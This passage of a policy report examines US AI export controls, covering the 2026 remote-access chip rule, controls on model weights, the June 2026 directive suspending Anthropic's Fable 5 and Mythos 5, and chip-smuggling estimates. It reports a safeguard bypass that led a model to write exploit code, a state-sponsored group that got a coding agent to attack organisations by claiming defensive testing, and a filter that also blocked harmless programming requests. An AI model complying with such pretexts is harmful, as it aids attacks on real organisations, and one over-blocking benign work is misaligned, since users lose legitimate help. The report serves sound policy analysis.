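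The new administration also preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. That same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle tier. A published cap would have made such deals harder, and a general right to buy chips would have given him less to offer.

BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish one. The old text stayed in the regulations in the meantime, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. A licence requirement in force since November 2023 caused particular trouble. It covered advanced chips supplied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that the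 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered this older requirement.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

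The rule formally rescinds the worldwide licence requirement, the three tiers and the entry on model weights. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo. Countries such as Poland no longer face a cap, but according to Morrison Foerster, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

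Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt in return for monthly reports.

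Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

In a smaller change, the rule removes some of the ways chip factories can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a, if the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to have an advanced processor made in Taiwan, even if the chip is not meant for AI.

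### Remote access above 12 million TPP

The other main part of the rule closes a gap dating from BIS's first decision on cloud computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. That left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad.

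BIS controls the chips that are rented out, but has not declared that renting them is an export. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may grant a licence.

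The requirement has no de minimis threshold, and it also covers chips already installed abroad. An operator that bought chips to serve Japanese customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

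Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 5,000 H100s in Johor. It needs a licence because the data centre would be in Malaysia, one of the five named countries. An American cloud company building next door does not need one, as long as the monthly reports are filed. The rule grades customers by headquarters, so either company would need a licence to rent 1,000 of its chips, or about 15.8 million TPP, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. An operator in Germany, which is not one of the five countries, would also need a licence for such a rental.

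The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share work. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres without anyone needing a licence. It could use them to run a model for many customers, since each site can answer requests separately. But connecting the sites to train one large model would probably make them count as linked.

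A developer with only 760 chips can still train a capable model, but more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same training would take about five months with 760. The threshold is therefore better at slowing Chinese developers and keeping them from the largest training runs than at denying them useful computing power altogether. It also doesn't seem to cover chips installed in the United States, because they are never exported.

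BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each user. The exemption spares ordinary Chinese online businesses, but chips used for recommendations can also train a language model, and an operator may struggle to tell whether a customer is using all its chips only for the exempt purpose.

### Predictability

An item tier is easy to apply because an exporter can compare a data sheet with a published number. A country tier is even easier because the exporter only has to check a list. In both cases, the uncertainty is over how long the classification will hold. The missile regime's threshold remained in its written rules for decades while American practice moved away from it, and the AI Diffusion Rule's country list was abandoned before its first compliance date.

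The November rule caused uncertainty even before BIS released its text. Three days before the release, Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reported that bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The industry had attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that after the release, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply but also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties.

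A headquarters test is the hardest of the three to apply because no data sheet or map shows who ultimately owns a customer. The rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which a small operator may not have the staff to do.

### The incentive to align

Country tiers give governments a reason to improve their licensing and police their ports, since they can ask for better treatment in return. Grading chips creates no such incentive, because a buyer can do nothing to move an H100 into a less sensitive category. Country tiers also account for the same chip being less worrying in Toronto than in Shenzhen. A system that graded only chips would have to treat both sales alike, and BIS, which has few staff, would have to spend as much time on Canadian orders as on doubtful ones.

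Country caps can also limit the total computing power that builds up in one place, which is the best technical argument for the AI Diffusion Rule. Frontier training uses many chips together, so a government worried about it cares more about where the next 100,000 H100s are going than about any single one.

Malaysia shows that pressure can work quickly. On 12 November it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with them. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

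But a willing government still needs information to enforce controls. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules because it did not know who was importing the chips, and that it had asked Washington for a list. The United States was asking Malaysia to police a trade on which American exporters had better records than Malaysia did. Malaysia also does not receive the four regimes' denial notices, because it belongs to none of them.

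Malaysia's cooperation also has limits. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies produce there, but not conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing for their own markets.

The incentive would be stronger if countries knew how to earn a better tier. The November rule is clearer about what Commerce may do to a country that tolerates evasion than about what a country must do to come off the list. Published requirements, such as a working licensing system, a register of large chip purchases and access for inspectors, would give Malaysia a reason to finish its law whatever it thinks of American policy.

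### Resentment and the search for other suppliers

When Washington sorts countries into tiers, some governments learn that it trusts them less than their neighbours. The AI Diffusion Rule put more than 100 countries in that position, including close allies. The November rule singles out only five and gives a specific reason for choosing them, so it should cause less offence overall, though it may cause more in those five. A Malaysian operator needs a licence to build in its own country while an American competitor does not, which makes the rule look partly like help for American cloud companies.

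American officials can answer that they have more power to investigate and punish companies headquartered in the United States. That justifies some difference in treatment, but it is less persuasive to a Malaysian operator with a clean record, who would have had a route to approval under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Governments that dislike depending on Washington can look for alternatives. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the United States can withdraw access to frontier AI within days and without regard to alliances. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, as a fallback. Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If tiers lead more countries to adopt these Chinese models, the United States will lose influence over how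 those countries use AI, even if few of them buy Chinese chips.

Item tiers cause less of this resentment, but they still cause some. The missile regime's Category I formally applies to every country, but the regime's members already have missiles, and countries without them can see that the rule favours the members.

### Evasion

Companies evade limits on items by designing products just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20, and buyers evade country tiers by shipping through countries with easier access. The Commerce Secretary can add such a country to the list, but only after officials notice the new route, and honest buyers there will then need licences too.

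Grading by headquarters stops a Chinese company from getting around country tiers by opening an office in Bangkok. The company can still act through another firm with different owners on paper, or move its headquarters. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and a regulator may find it hard to decide when such a company is no longer Chinese.

Blacklisting named companies faces similar problems, since the owners can set up new ones. Megaspeed may also still be able to obtain weaker chips despite being blacklisted, according to Shilov (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

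The remote-access control is harder to evade at the scale that matters most for frontier AI. Only a large data centre can supply 50,000 linked chips, and its operator has a lot to lose if BIS cuts off its supply. Many small operators can supply 1,000, and some of them will not ask who owns the customer.

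## Controls on model weights and on access to models

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, but it does not control the AI models that run on the chips. A government can control a model by restricting exports of its weights or by restricting who uses it over the internet. The United States has tried both, but it never enforced its control on weights and withdrew its control on access after 18 days.

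### How weights differ from chips

A thief who copies a model's weights can make any number of further copies at almost no cost, whereas 1,000 chips smuggled into China remain 1,000 chips, which need a data centre and eventually wear out. Refusing later licences does not recover stolen weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

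BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Model designs and supporting code are often public, or engineers can work them out, but producing equivalent weights requires another training run.

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a rival, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Controls on access to the model would not stop someone who stole the weights. But controls on weights would not stop an engineer in a restricted country from asking an American model for missile guidance code, because the weights would never leave the American data centre.

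### Published information and the encryption precedent

The regimes' controls on software and technology exclude whatever is in the public domain. American dual-use law similarly excludes "published" information, which includes anything on a public website that readers may pass on freely. The exclusion in the American rules for weapons technology is narrower and covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries.

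The exclusion for published information makes sense for a textbook, because a licence cannot keep secret what anyone can read. For AI, it has the odd result that a company might need a licence to send its model weights to one laboratory in India, but not to post the same file on a public website.

Governments had a similar problem with encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to break as a 40-bit one.

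In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as books, which export controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated free speech, but the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

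By the late 1990s, foreign companies sold strong encryption too, and American companies needed it for online shopping and banking. In January 2000 the United States began to allow exports of mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. It also allowed exports of publicly available source code without a review, as long as the exporter told the government where to find it. Wassenaar members dropped their key-length limit for mass-market products in December 2000.

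Open-weight models resemble encryption software, since anyone can download them and no government can recall them. The comparison is weaker for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can recreate frontier weights without many chips and months of training.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

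The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control on model weights, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items*. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, required a licence to send any country the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A total of 10²⁶ operations is about five times the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4. At 40 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform that many.

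The licence exception for the 18 favoured allies covered weights as well as chips. Other licence applications faced a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also set security conditions for storing weights in riskier countries, because American developers may need to keep copies abroad to serve foreign customers quickly.

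BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A developer in India that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American licence to send its own weights to Brazil.

The rule did not cover open-weight models or the use of closed models through apps and programming interfaces. BIS wanted people around the world to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places. That was a coherent policy against theft and copying, but it did not protect against a hostile user with an ordinary account.

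BIS did not enforce 4E091, but left it in the regulations until it rescinded the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The entry was therefore still there in June 2026, when the government decided to restrict two models by other means.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

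On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

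The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 14 June, cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 120 people eventually signed it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access.

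On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable stayed offline. The government released the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it cared mainly about who the users were. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government.

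On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

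### Whether remote use is an export

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

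Both powers concern exports, and BIS had long held that using software remotely, like renting computing power, is not an export. Its opinions to that effect were still on its website in June 2026. As Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a foreigner could run software on an American server without an export licence if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary Fable users received none of these, only answers.

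Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

The government could argue that access to a powerful model is like access to technical knowledge, and that giving a foreigner access is therefore a deemed export. Reddie (2026) describes this reasoning in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* and considers it open to debate. One difficulty is that controlled technology has to be information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one.

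The argument is stronger for particular answers. A Just Security article argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, and that the developer who gave the user access is the exporter. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions, and each produced information that the weapons-technology rules probably cover. An answer to one user does not count as published, and it may combine public facts into something new. This would justify action against answers about missiles or radar, but not requiring a licence for every question a foreigner asks.

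BIS often uses is-informed letters to stop chip exports to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one as broad as the letter to Anthropic. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

The process was also unusual, because other departments had not reviewed the decision, as BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be right for the regulation on military intelligence, but the letter also relied on the 2018 act, and the four members of Congress pointed out that the act has its own requirements for interagency review and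 public notice.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks, which may have ended the dispute before a court could rule on it.

### The stated reason and the critics

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. The worry had a basis, since Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

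The attackers had used the model remotely, so a control on weights would not have stopped them. They had also got the model to comply by falsely claiming that its work was defensive testing. An intelligence service capable of that can probably also lie about its users' nationality, so a ban on foreign users would mainly have kept out those who were honest about where they came from.

Critics also doubted that the bypass gave anyone a new capability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all could write the same exploit demonstration. If the result is right, the directive could not have kept that ability from China, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and referred to the Commerce Department's Center for AI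 Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards had been extraordinarily strong even before the new filter.

No developer knows how to make a model immune to such bypasses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the same standard would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set by law.

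Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The suspicion was hard to dispel because the letter was secret.

On the public evidence, the government had good reason to worry about a model with Mythos's abilities but a weak case that this bypass had made Fable dangerous. But the directive gave the voluntary process more force. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process.

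### Allies without an exemption

ECCN 4E091 had an exception for close allies, but the June letter had none, so it applied equally to a hospital in Canada and an intelligence agency in Russia. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British officials then lost access along with everyone else.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The first exemption did little to help them, because Anthropic restored Mythos only to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the company was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Sobhan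 notes that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

None of the four regimes listed AI models or had a procedure for consulting allies about access to them. A prior agreement could have specified which governments the United States would warn and which defenders would keep access during a dispute. It would not have needed a new treaty or consensus at Wassenaar.

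### What a shared entry for weights would need

Members of a supplier group would first need a threshold. Developers can calculate the number of training operations in advance, so a limit such as 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply. But the number of operations doesn't directly measure what a model can do. On the same 40 per cent assumption, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the limit. More efficient training weakens this limit, as it does the limits on chips.

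Testing a model's abilities would be more direct. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already do this for cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Another simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Test scores are less stable than chip specifications because they depend on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Wassenaar's criteria call for a clear and objective specification, so members would also have to agree on a test procedure. A workable control list entry could use the number of training operations to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which weights need a licence. Because list changes take a long time, a government could act sooner on its own. Mayer Brown suggests BIS publish technical parameters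 in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry.

Access would need a separate rule. Fable and Mythos had the same weights, so an entry on weights would have treated them alike, although their safeguards made them very different to use. Members could draw on the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass of a model's safeguards by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon researchers' technique would probably have scored low on added capability.

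Members would also have to agree on how well developers must protect model weights, because a copy stolen from the country with the weakest security is as useful as any other. The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule applied to weights stored abroad. A shared standard should also cover the developer's own data centres, where the original weights are stored.

Foreign staff also need an exemption. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and under American law their access to a controlled model could count as a deemed export. Without an exemption, a new control could bar a Canadian researcher from using a model she had helped to build. Universities and defence contractors handle similar cases with technology control plans, under which they screen staff, log their use of internal systems, limit access and run regular audits. A shared entry could let employees covered by such a plan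 work without individual licences.

### Chinese open-weight models

The hardest problem for any such entry is that Chinese developers publish weights that anyone can download. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and a week later the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
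|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated corporate network: average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated corporate network: full attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 performed much worse, especially on the hardest kind of exploit, but it may have been only a few months behind. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models completed just over half of a simulated attack on a company and never finished it. If the two simulations were comparable, Kimi K3 reached that level about four months later. Developers on both sides have released newer models since July, so the gap may have changed.

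For an attacker, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is probably smaller than these results suggest. The institutes tested the closed models without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and its users can run their own copies unmonitored.

American policy has mostly left open weights alone. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended monitoring the risks and the gap between open and closed models, and acting if the risks passed set thresholds. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the voluntary review framework the White House completed in August 2026 apparently does not cover open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies they were considering extending it to them.

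A supplier group could require companies in its member states to get permission before publishing the most capable weights. It would have to end the public-domain exemption for those models, and American developers could challenge the change in court on free-speech grounds, as programmers did with export controls on encryption. The Chinese developer Moonshot could still publish its weights unless China agreed to similar limits.

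Without China, a shared control-list entry can reasonably cover only closed models that are clearly more capable than the best open-weight model. Wassenaar's criterion of foreign availability leads to the same limit, and members would have to raise the threshold whenever a better open-weight model appeared. Such an entry would probably have covered the weights of Mythos 5 in June 2026. It would not have covered the exploit demonstration that led to the directive, since Kimi K2.7 could already produce it.

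## What supplier controls have measurably achieved

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted, so Kimi K3's fairly narrow gap with the best American models does not by itself show that the chip controls failed. Research on the older regimes has the same problem, which researchers can partly solve by comparing countries, products or companies that the controls affected differently.

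### Trade among regime members

Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, tested whether countries trade more with each other when they belong to the same regime. They used data from 1965 to 2010 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Joint members traded considerably more relative to non-members. The increase was about as large as that from a preferential trade agreement, though it varied between regimes.

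This result is good for exporters in member states but is weak evidence about security. The study measures total exports and counts cars the same as machine tools, so a rise in trade between Germany and Japan does not show that either country sold less to Iraq.

In *Exporting Mass Destruction?*, Fuhrmann (2008) analysed the dual-use exports that the United States, which did most to build the regimes, licensed to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. Democracies received more of them, but countries that had or were seeking weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily receive less. Licensing officers may still have been careful, approving harmless uses and refusing dangerous ones in the same country.

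Both studies leave a selection problem unresolved. Governments choose whether to join a regime, and existing members choose whom to admit. A state may therefore join because it has already decided to stop selling or seeking dangerous technology. Members could then behave better than non-members even if the regime changed nothing.

Timing causes a similar problem. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) found that both the rules on dual-use goods and the trade in them respond to changes in the security environment. When tension with a country rises, exports to it may fall because governments have tightened their controls or because companies no longer trust the customer.

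### The Condor II missile and Iraq's imports

Case histories can show how a control affected a particular weapons programme, although other causes are usually present. Supporters of the missile regime often cite the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on in the 1980s with help from European companies. Its designers wanted it to carry about 500 kilograms for up to 1,000 kilometres, which would have put it in Category I.

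After the regime began in 1987, the United States pressed European governments to stop their companies from helping the missile project. In 1988 American prosecutors charged several people with trying to send missile materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew from the project the following year, and Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s.

The loss of foreign suppliers clearly hurt the programme, but Argentina was also short of money, and its new president wanted better relations with Washington. Argentina joined the missile regime in 1993, after giving up the missile. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore credit the regime with restraint that came before membership.

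The Condor case also shows the limits of blocking one route. Iraq never got the missile, but its engineers extended the range of the Scuds it had bought from the Soviet Union, and Iraq fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme relied on dual-use goods from Western companies, which shows that the export controls of the 1980s failed, but also that better controls could have slowed the programme. Iraq did not rebuild it in the 1990s, though UN inspectors and a broad trade embargo probably did more to prevent this than the regimes' new control lists.

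### Centrifuges with and without foreign help

Gas centrifuges are the hardest test for supplier controls. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s, took the designs home and later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology abroad.

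In October 2003 Western governments used intelligence on a supply network to divert a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Ordinary licensing had not stopped the parts, which came from a factory in Malaysia, outside all four regimes. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. After years of buying designs and parts, it was still far from producing enriched uranium.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that many developing countries now have engineers and workshops good enough to build a basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help. He concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. MIT News reports that he also concluded existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped these programmes. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that access to technology had stopped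 being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore wanted governments to reconsider how much effort they put into restricting supply.

Those who pursue nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes on their own, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Carnegie 2010). At a Carnegie event that year, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright presented books on this outside help, which comes from governments, companies and smugglers.

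The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Kemp's argument concerns what states can do if they have to, while Kroenig and Albright described what states usually did when help was available. A government that could build a centrifuge in ten years may still prefer to buy one if that takes only three. A count of the countries that succeeded also doesn't show how many others the controls slowed or deterred.

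The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took much the same view twenty years earlier. Its report *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) concluded that controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons but do make acquiring them harder. The realistic aim is therefore to delay buyers or make them pay more, and only sometimes to deny them the capability altogether.

### How many AI chips smugglers have taken to China

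Smuggling is the most direct measure of how much a chip control leaks. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. For the export side, they listed the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, discounted doubtful claims, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. The median estimate was about 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. They then averaged simulated results from both methods.

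The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is detected. The researchers considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The true total would be ten times the number detected if the share is 10 per cent, but only a quarter higher than that number if it is 80 per cent.

| Smuggled into China, H100-equivalents | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
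| 2024, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2024 and 2025, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about black-market sellers from CNAS. An error in the CNAS assumptions would therefore affect all three. CNAS (2025) described its result as a distribution of possible outcomes, extrapolated from known cases.

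Much of the case evidence also concerns two companies. Cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

American prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro, including a co-founder, over servers worth $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the indictment does not name the company itself. FDD puts the defendants' shipments in April and May 2025 at $150 million, while Epoch AI puts them at $510 million. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China.

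According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States has since blacklisted, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, though this does not prove that they are in China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

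Other cases are better proved but much smaller. In one, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s.

Customs data provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but those reasons probably don't explain all of a sixfold difference.

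If the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the world's total. Smuggling on this scale is a serious leak, but the controls still affected the buyers. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets fewer of them.

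### China's largest data centres

Satellite images give a rough idea of what Chinese companies have been able to build. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

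The Huawei Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 104,000 by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

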